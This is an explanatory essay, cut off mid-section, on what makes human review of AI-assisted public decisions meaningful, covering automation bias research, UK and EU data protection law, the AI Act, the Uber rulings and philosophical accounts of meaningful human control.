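# Meaningful human involvement in AI-assisted decisions, and how trust in them becomes habit

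## What an AI-assisted decision is and why a person is kept in it

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a score, ranking or recommendation about a particular case, and a person has the final say. Doctors read scans this way, some judges see a risk score before sentencing, and public officials increasingly use AI when deciding benefit claims. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) reports that state benefit programmes in the United States use AI for document processing, fraud detection and eligibility work. Maryland has contracted with the AI developer Anthropic for an assistant that will help caseworkers verify documents in a programme that processes more than 150,000 of them by hand each month. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, explains that the European Union's AI Act classes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for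 essential benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them. Legislators have since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

Rules of this kind are based on the assumption that a person who has the final say will use it. But the file looks the same whether the signer made a decision or merely passed along the system's output.

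### One application, from data to payment

Suppose an officer in a benefits office has 1,000 applications to review. For each one, a software tool recommends granting or refusing the benefit. The tool is right in 950 cases and wrong in 50. In some of the 50, it recommends refusing people who qualify, and in the others it recommends granting the benefit to people who do not. Nothing on the screen shows the officer which recommendations are wrong.

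One of the applicants is a warehouse worker who lost her job in the spring. Her application data consists of the form she filled in, the documents she uploaded, and a wage record from a government register. The register still shows a salary because her former employer was late in reporting that her contract had ended. From this data, the tool calculates a score that estimates how likely she is to qualify. The score falls below a cut-off, so the tool recommends refusal. The officer's screen shows her name, the recommendation, a line reading "income above limit", and two buttons, one to confirm and one to change. Her dismissal letter is in the file, two clicks away. If the officer confirms, she is sent a refusal and receives no money.

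The officer has no influence on the first part of this path, because other people chose the register and set the cut-off, and the score already exists when the case reaches him. Between the screen and the refusal letter, he can open the file, telephone the applicant, ask the employer for a date, and turn the refusal into a grant. After the letter, the outcome can change only if she appeals, which leaves the work of correcting it to her.

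*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes almost the same failure for Avola, a Dutch tool that supports benefits caseworkers. A check against official records fails because the data are out of date, the caseworker does not notice, and an eligible person goes without benefits. This scenario is also hypothetical, but it starts from a problem that ombudsman staff had raised.

A broadly similar system is in use in the United Kingdom. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lets people who have just claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that uses claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them, and the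 claimant can appeal. The employee sees no risk rating and is not told that a model referred the request. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so the fact that a case reaches the employee is only weak evidence against the claimant. DWP states that a human makes every payment decision, yet it compares payment times for the referred requests with those for requests "approved automatically". Most likely, a person makes every refusal but approves only some of the payments.

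### Following, overriding and missing

In the benefits office, the tool's output of "grant" or "refuse" is its recommendation, so approving a recommendation often means refusing an applicant. The officer is the reviewer, the person who sees the output and can accept or change it before it takes effect. If he changes the warehouse worker's result from "refuse" to "grant", he overrides the tool. If he confirms "refuse" because the tool recommended it, he relies on the tool.

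Reliance means acting on the output, whatever one's attitude towards it. An officer may think poorly of the tool and follow it anyway because the queue is long. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people online judged, with AI advice, whether university students were on course to graduate. The trust participants reported correlated only weakly with how often they followed the advice, which is a reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

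Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The officer's refusal is a sign of bias because the dismissal letter was in the file. If the officer had only the wage record, the refusal would still be a mistake, but not a sign of bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older description by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

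The bias produces two kinds of error. The officer who confirms the warehouse worker's refusal despite the letter commits an error of commission, because he follows a wrong recommendation. An error of omission happens when the tool fails to flag a problem and the officer misses it too. Suppose the tool normally flags inconsistent documents, but in another file it does not flag two conflicting addresses. An officer working without the tool would have compared them, but this one does not check. Omissions can have more serious consequences than a wrong address. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that picks out claimants' messages that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer those sooner. If the model missed a desperate message because of its wording, that message would wait with the routine ones unless somebody was still reading them with the same care.

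In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error. Eighty students responded to gauges and map markers in a simulated flying task, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

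Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this, since participants estimated its reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent when it was really 94. The aid also improved performance overall. The group with it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. The participants were students doing a short laboratory task. A benefits officer has more time per case but, unlike them, has no instrument that he knows to be always right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also found both benefit and harm in a task closer to casework, where correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 per cent.

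### Deciding each case, monitoring many, designing the system

A person in the officer's position is usually called a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this role with two that are further from the individual decision. A person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, while a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

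Suppose the tool in a benefits office settled routine claims by itself while a supervisor watched a dashboard. She could halt the whole batch if refusals suddenly doubled, but she would not have opened the warehouse worker's file, and one outdated wage record would not show up on the dashboard. The analyst who chose the wage register and set the cut-off is even further from the individual claims. He influenced all 1,000 outcomes without deciding any claim himself, and if he left once the tool was running, he does not see even the totals. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) call whoever introduces such a system the strategic decision-maker and the person who settles each case the practical decision-maker. They add that the practical decision-maker, whom people usually expect to correct the system, can also work against the goals for which it was introduced.

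*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, between people who carry out a task with an AI system and people who oversee how the task is going. In its medical example, the radiologist who reads a scan with the tool belongs to the first group, and a senior colleague who audits the diagnoses belongs to the second. The benefits officer does both jobs, since he decides the claim and also checks the tool that helps him decide it.

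It would be a mistake to read much into the bare fact that he is there. The European Commission's expert group, as Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* quotes it, defined the human-in-the-loop approach as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", and a person who never intervenes can have that capability. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that public-sector algorithms typically already leave the final decision to a human. On Green's reading, laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions therefore miss many of the cases that cause public outcry, and they may encourage agencies to add a nominal human. (Data protection authorities and courts have tests for telling nominal involvement from the meaningful kind.)

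### Four purposes

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may fill. Some, such as protecting jobs or slowing a system down, have little to do with whether decisions are correct. Four purposes matter most for a benefits office: catching errors, taking responsibility for the decision, giving the affected person a hearing, and making the exercise of power legitimate.

An AI system's output may be factually wrong, as with the stale wage record. It may also be right as a general rule but wrong for this applicant's circumstances, or fit the data but carry a systemic bias. Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, the system Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud, as a cautionary example. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and, when no answer came, began taking money from wages and tax refunds without any human involvement.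 A later audit put its error rate at 93 per cent. Among findings that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were wrong, which is much lower but still very high. The comparison is imperfect, because the cases that went to a reviewer may have differed from those that did not.

Reviewers also help catch errors by leaving a record that others can use to judge the tool. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct when the employee then declines the request. The model referred people in some age groups more often than the comparison group, and those referrals were correct less often. DWP decided to retrain the model. If employees had declined every request the model referred, every referral would have counted as correct, whatever the person's age group.

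The office can tell the warehouse worker which officer refused her, and a manager or a tribunal can ask him to account for the refusal. Crootof and colleagues think holding him responsible may be fair if he has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. If he lacks them, he is what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone: he absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and the people who built or bought the system are protected. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should take this into account when assigning responsibility instead of looking for a scapegoat.

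The clearest case for a hearing is in Osborn v Parole Board (2013), where the UK Supreme Court considered when the board owes a prisoner an oral hearing. As Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* recounts, Lord Reed accepted that fair procedures tend to produce better decisions but said this was not their only purpose. A person who has no say in a decision about his own life is likely to feel a sense of injustice, and a fair procedure respects his dignity. According to UKSC Blog's *Case comment R Osborn v Parole Board 2 cases 2013 UKSC 61*, a hearing may therefore be due even where it may not help the board decide. A later judgment, *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board*, quotes Lord Reed on the prisoner's "legitimate interest in being able to participate" in such a decision. These cases did not concern software, but the reasoning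 applies well enough to someone whose income depends on an official's decision and who knows things about her life that are not in any register.

People disagree about how much a person affected by a decision gains from having a human involved in it. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong claim, that human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane, from a weaker one, that the human matters for what he does, such as taking account of the affected person's circumstances or letting her contest the result. They find the weaker claim more palatable. It also demands more of the officer, because his involvement would count under the strong claim even if he never read the file.

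Legitimacy concerns the office more than the individual applicant. A state that withholds money from people owes them reasons they can examine and challenge. Lord Reed tied fair procedure to the rule of law on similar grounds, since hearing the person affected helps keep officials' conduct within the law. *AllotNet* makes this a design rule. The system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own", so that a rejected applicant always has someone to ask why. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data influenced them far more than the type of decision-maker. They also warn that a human can make a decision seem legitimate without giving accurate reasons for it.

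### Where the purposes come apart

Suppose the officer in the illustrative office corrects 20 of the tool's 50 errors but also overturns 20 recommendations that were right. The office still makes 50 wrong decisions, as many as if it had always followed the tool, so on accuracy alone it could do without him. But he also gives a hearing to every applicant the tool marked for refusal, by telephoning them, listening to what they say, and changing some of the outcomes because of it.

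An applicant whom he wrongly turned down might reply that she would rather have had the money. She has a point, and if his conversations had made him less accurate than the tool, the office would have had to choose between accuracy and giving applicants a conversation that could affect the outcome. Still, he changed 40 outcomes, even though he added no accuracy overall. The telephone calls were more than a courtesy because what applicants told him could change the decision.

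A check can also catch errors without anyone listening to the people affected. A second program that compared each wage record with the employer's latest filing might catch 40 of the 50 errors, more than the officer did. DWP hides the model's part from its employees to protect their independence of judgment, which should help with errors, but an employee who does not know that a model picked out a request cannot tell the claimant so.

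All this describes an officer who is paying attention. By the end of the pile, the tool has been right about nineteen times for every time it was wrong, and he may not have noticed the errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that high caseloads degrade case-by-case control into rubber-stamping, which is approving the output without considering whether it is right for the case. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment. If the officer is rubber-stamping, he lets errors through and leaves the dismissal letter unopened, yet his name is still on every decision and the office can still call each one human. His screen, two buttons and authority are the same as on the first morning, but by the thousandth approval he may no longer serve the purposes for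 which the office kept him there.

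## When the law counts human involvement as meaningful

A benefits officer who confirms refusals without opening the files still has the final say, but that is not enough under data protection law in the United Kingdom and the European Union. If his involvement was not meaningful, the decision to refuse the warehouse worker is solely automated, and different rules apply to it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which London's technology and innovation office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review determines whether a decision is solely automated, and that organisations also have to carry it out to comply with the law.

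### What depends on the classification

The UK GDPR is the data protection regulation that the UK kept when it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of that regulation with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" when "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

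The other three articles cover significant decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly weighty effect on a person, such as granting or refusing a benefit. If such a decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. Article 22B is stricter for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation may take a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. An officer's inattention could therefore make some decisions on disability claims unlawful.

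The UK regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was to become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) distinguishes human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, which happens after a solely automated decision and only if a person requests it.

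If the office believes its officer's review is meaningful when he reads nothing, the warehouse worker gets no real review before the refusal. The office also does not offer her the safeguards after it, because it thinks they do not apply. LOTI points out that decisions outside Article 22 often carry review and transparency duties from other sources, and she can still bring an ordinary benefits appeal, but nobody tells her that software in effect refused her.

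The UK reform reduces the temptation to add a human in name only, which Green warned about. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated significant decisions, with a few exceptions. An organisation can now automate most of them openly if it provides the safeguards. The temptation remains for decisions that use health data and the other cases that Article 22B restricts.

For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a much weaker test. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who can click "accept" or "reject" has that opportunity even if he reads nothing, so rubber-stamping would pass. Both tests are in the same section of the same Act, so it is hard to argue that Parliament meant a mere opportunity to count as meaningful involvement everywhere else. Under Article 22D, the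 Secretary of State can still make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to determine whether a particular kind of process counts as meaningful involvement. A minister could use that power to close a loophole or to let a cursory review count.

### The regulator's draft criteria

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

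The reviewer should apply these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody picks get no meaningful human involvement. People who only enter the data do not count as meaningfully involved. Neither do the system's designers, who finish their work long before anyone submits an application. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the human took part.

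One of the ICO's examples suggests that a fairly modest review can be enough. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager asked the employee why she was late.

ICO's guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In August, Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that ICO had indicated final guidance for that summer. It also reported that a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027. On 13 November, ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Until a court rules on the point, "every time" is the regulator's reading of the Act. But the wording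 of Article 22A supports that reading, because it refers to involvement in the taking of "the decision" and not in the process as a whole.

The reading also predates the Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's view then that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

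### Red, amber and green

The best evidence of how organisations apply the test comes from recruitment. The ICO made enquiries from March 2025 to January 2026 (Chambers, *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*), covering more than 30 employers (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*). These employers used tools that score candidates for "fit" based on written applications and skills tests.

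Most of the employers told ICO that their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

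In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the recruiting manager can also open each candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores. She starts with the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she rubber-stamped the red rejections and that these were solely automated decisions. Under the same written procedure, she may have properly reviewed a green candidate in the same round. So an employer's accurate description of the procedure does not show that any particular candidate received a meaningful review.

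ICO does not say how many of the employers fell short, and the employers it spoke to were not a random sample, so the study gives no rate for recruitment generally. It does cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for the guidance, cites a survey in which 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. It attributes the low figure partly to the many organisations that keep some human involvement and class their systems as "decision support", the same label the employers in the recruitment study gave their tools. The assessment also cites research on AI adopters in which 84 per cent said they check automated outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking, but the manager in the case study could have given both answers in good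 faith.

Suppose instead that the tool in the illustrative benefits office recommends 700 grants and 300 refusals, and the officer opens the file for every refusal but confirms the grants without reading the files. On the ICO's reading, the 300 refusals have meaningful human involvement and the 700 grants are solely automated. Few of the 700 applicants will complain, but the office still owes them the safeguards, because Article 22A covers legal effects of any kind, whereas the parallel rules for law enforcement cover only adverse ones.

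### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR keeps wording that the UK has abandoned. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", as quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists contract, legal obligation and consent as the only grounds for such decisions in the EU, and organisations must still provide safeguards. Token human review is therefore riskier for an organisation in the EU, where it may mean that the decision was unlawful from the start, than in the UK, where it usually means that the organisation has failed to provide safeguards.

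Before the UK reform, the European data protection authorities explained the word "solely" in joint guidelines. Zwenne (2022) quotes their example of an automated process that produces what is in effect a recommendation. If a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision, the decision is not solely automated. The Dutch authority took the same position in July 2025. Its guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

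The ICO's draft refers instead to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which could matter to the warehouse worker. The tool based its recommendation on the wage register. An officer who checked the register, saw a salary and confirmed the refusal would have considered the data behind the recommendation, but no other factor. That would arguably satisfy the UK wording but not the European one. The European version is better suited to catching errors, because a reviewer who considers only the data the tool used will tend to repeat its mistakes.

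The Court of Justice of the EU considered an earlier step in the process in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (Case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank that took the decision could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so.

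The judgment makes it harder to rely on a human at the end of the process. If a bank employee almost always refuses applicants with low scores, the decision that matters was made before the file reached her. The Court did not say how strongly a person must draw on a score for this to be true, and its case involved two separate companies. A benefits office that runs its own tool is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap that concerned the Court is smaller there.

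In the Netherlands, the state secretaries for finance came to doubt whether the tax administration's profiling was lawful. But the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that an agency may use software to select cases by risk without specific legislation, provided that it has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and that staff then assess the selected cases with meaningful human intervention. Under that advice, the lawfulness of the selection depends on the quality of the review that follows it.

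### Uber and Ola

Courts have also had to judge companies' claims that a person was involved. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had notified some of its drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and they lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. These drivers argued that the decisions were solely automated, while Uber said that humans had been involved. The court looked at the facts and found the reviews to be "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

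The finding had practical consequences because Article 22 brings a right to information with it. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests to know how the algorithms worked. According to WageIndicator, the requests in the Ola case included ones about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the deactivations and their relative weight, so that drivers could challenge them. A lower court later found that Uber had not done so for two drivers, and the drivers' union, ADCU, reports that the company was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

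The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber disputes this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final judgment yet.

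For an office that has a reviewer, the 2023 rulings are more instructive than the fine, because the appeal court accepted that reviews had taken place and still gave them no weight. The fine rests on a finding that no person was involved. A collective claim now before the Dutch courts would extend Article 22 to much smaller decisions. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants allege that Uber breaches the article by automatically setting the driver's pay for each trip and choosing who is offered the ride. If they win, it is hard to see how a person could review each of those decisions before it takes effect.

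### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 14 also names automation bias, which the overseer must be able to remain aware of, particularly where the system gives recommendations for people to decide on. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

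These duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated, so an office could not escape them by showing that its officer reads every file. They are not yet in force. The December 2027 date for benefits tools also covers hiring and other listed areas. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) also gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

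Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of the Dutch guidance, uses Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret the GDPR. The two only partly match. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is different from resisting it in a given case, and a provider might try to meet that requirement with a warning in the manual.

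### Five conditions and their hard cases

The UK and EU rules overlap enough to yield a common list.

| Condition | ICO's draft guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | When an office can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review before the decision takes effect | Oversight while the system is in use | Before launch |
| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output | Before launch, though pressure can build up later |
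| Competence | Training in the system's logic, limitations and risks | Understanding of its capacities and limits | At training, then at intervals |
| Information | Relevant data and factors | Means of interpreting the output | Mostly before launch |
| Actual consideration | Assessment of every decision | Awareness of automation bias | Only case by case |

Timing is harder to judge when a process has stages. Suppose a bank's system freezes an account on suspicion of fraud and an employee reviews the case three days later. She is in time to decide whether to close the account, but the customer could not pay the rent for those three days. The ICO treats such a freeze as potentially a significant decision in its own right. If it is one, the employee's review came too late for it, however careful she was. Uber's argument that its suspensions were brief has the same problem, because a suspended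 driver cannot earn.

An officer can have full formal authority to override a system but little in practice. For example, he may be allowed to change any recommendation, but each change needs a written justification and a manager's signature, while confirming takes one click. An office can reasonably want reasons for departing from a tool that is usually right. However, the ICO's view in 2019 was that reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If the officer knows that his overrides count against him at his annual appraisal, he probably fails this condition even though he can change any recommendation.

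How much the reviewer must understand depends on how the result was produced. To correct the warehouse worker's result, he needs to know that employers report late, but he doesn't need to understand the mathematics. If the screen instead showed "elevated risk" because of a pattern across 200 variables, he could check each fact in the file, find nothing wrong, and still have no way of judging the inference. This is presumably why Article 22A singles out profiling, which, as the ICO notes, reviewers often find difficult to explain or challenge. The reviewer could set the score aside and decide from the file alone, which would be meaningful involvement but would defeat much of the purpose of buying the tool.

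The information condition is hard to apply to DWP's employees. The ICO's draft expects a reviewer to understand the system, but these employees do not know that a model referred the request. Yet they examine the claim itself, and no risk rating pushes them towards refusal, so it would be odd to call their refusals solely automated. The more sensible reading is that reviewers need enough information about the case to reach a different result, and need to know about the tool only as far as its output could influence their decision.

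Actual consideration is the hardest condition to pin down, because the time a reviewer spends is a poor guide to it. If an applicant's own form gives an income three times the limit, an officer can read it, see that refusal is right and confirm it within ten seconds. He can also scroll through the warehouse worker's file for two minutes while thinking about something else. The question in the ICO's recruitment report is whether the person merely applied the system's outcome "without meaningful consideration of whether the automated decision was appropriate". That is the right question, but it leaves open what has to go on in the officer's head, which is a matter for philosophical accounts of control.

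### What an office checks at launch

An office can settle most of this before the first application arrives. It can schedule the review before the letter goes out, write the officer's powers into his job description, train him, and make the documents easy to open. The usual legal paperwork encourages offices to do this early. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised that compliance with Article 22 should be an integral part of the data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis an organisation carries out before it starts risky data processing. Article 14 of the AI Act is also largely a design requirement.

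An impact assessment can record that the officer will have time to consider each case, but not whether he actually does so. Suppose that in the illustrative office he reads the first 300 files properly, and then, as the queue grows and the tool keeps being right, starts confirming without looking. On the ICO's reading, his decisions become solely automated from the 301st application onwards. The warehouse worker's application is number 640, so the safeguards of Article 22C should now apply to her. But the office does not know this, and it drafted its refusal letter on the assumption that a person would decide.

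Monitoring could in principle catch the change, and in 2019 the ICO was already recommending that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system. But agreement proves little when the tool is right 95 per cent of the time. The record that the ICO wants organisations to keep would help only if it showed what the officer had looked at. A log with his name, the outcome and the time of the click would look the same for application 300 and application 640.

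## What real control over a decision requires

The legal tests do not settle what counts as considering a file. Philosophers have long worked on the related problem of when a person controls an act well enough to be held responsible for it. Later writers on AI have built on the answer Fischer and Ravizza gave in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998).

### Guidance control

They call the relevant kind of control guidance control. A person has it when the act comes from a process that is his own and responds to reasons. In the benefits office, that process might be reading the file and comparing it with the rules, or it might be pressing "confirm" whenever a new name appears. Both can end in the same click, so under this theory, control depends on the process that led to it.

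A process responds to reasons if it would have produced a different decision had there been sufficient reason for one. It is harder to say how reliably it must do so. Fischer and Ravizza think it is too strict to require that the process would follow sufficient reasons every time. An officer who would miss one letter in a hundred when tired would then not be responsible for any of his refusals. But they think it is too lax to require only one possible case in which he would respond. Suppose he would see that an applicant with £900 a month qualifies, but not that one with £800 does. He would respond to a reason in one case without having grasped the income rule. Under their own standard, moderate responsiveness, which lies in between, the officer must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but it is enough if he would sometimes act on them.

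That imbalance suits a theory of responsibility. If the officer reads the dismissal letter, sees that the warehouse worker qualifies, and refuses her anyway because he wants to go home, he is surely responsible for the refusal. But for her, an officer who sees the reason and ignores it is no better than one who never saw it. A reviewer therefore has to act on reasons more reliably than responsibility alone requires.

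The process must also be the person's own. Fischer (2006) writes in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that people usually acquire this ownership gradually, through moral education, as they come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He cannot blame the coin, and an officer who decides to confirm whatever the tool recommends is in much the same position. Brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging take ownership away, so an officer might have a partial excuse if someone had built his screen to steer him towards "confirm" without his noticing.

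### Tracking and tracing

When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. A person can be in the loop and control nothing that matters, for example if all they do is press a button when a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose treating the people and the machine as one decision process and applying both parts of guidance control to it.

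The first condition, tracking, is that this process responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To make it exact, they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Someone watches Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. He does win. But rain had interrupted play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, yet he does not know who won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick's remedy is to require that the belief would follow the fact in both directions. For a benefits decision, that gives two conditionals:

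- if the applicant qualified, the process would grant the benefit;
- if she did not qualify, the process would refuse it.

A system can fail these requirements and still produce right answers for a long time. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs it was trained on contained snow. The benefits tool has a similar weakness, since it responds to the wage register and not to whether the applicant still has a salary. The tool and the officer together can still track whether the warehouse worker qualifies, provided the officer opens the letter.

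The reasons a system must track can be the operator's, but also those of designers, policy-makers or legislators. A system that decided every claim alone could therefore be under meaningful human control if it followed the legislature's reasons closely enough and somebody understood and answered for it. Data protection law would still class its decisions as solely automated. Human control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame precisely because they have control over it.

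The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for it. In the usual philosophical examples, responsibility traces back to an earlier act by the same person. A drunk driver who cannot control the car is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink. With software, one person can have the first kind of understanding while another has the second. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

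The same thing could happen in the benefits office. The analyst who chose the wage register knows that employers report late but assumes that officers will catch the consequences. The officer knows that his name is on the letter but believes the register is up to date. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) calls this a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Part of the remedy is to check for problems in advance. A pilot is supposed to check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and the designers are supposed to make that check possible. Similarly, the officer could ask how old the wage data can be before he starts his first batch.

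### Conditions for effective oversight

Someone in the chain has to satisfy tracing, but it doesn't have to be the officer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the individual who supervises a system. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

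Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or if nobody in her workplace acts on what she does. An unattractive option can still be real, such as stopping a machine when that would halt an entire production line.

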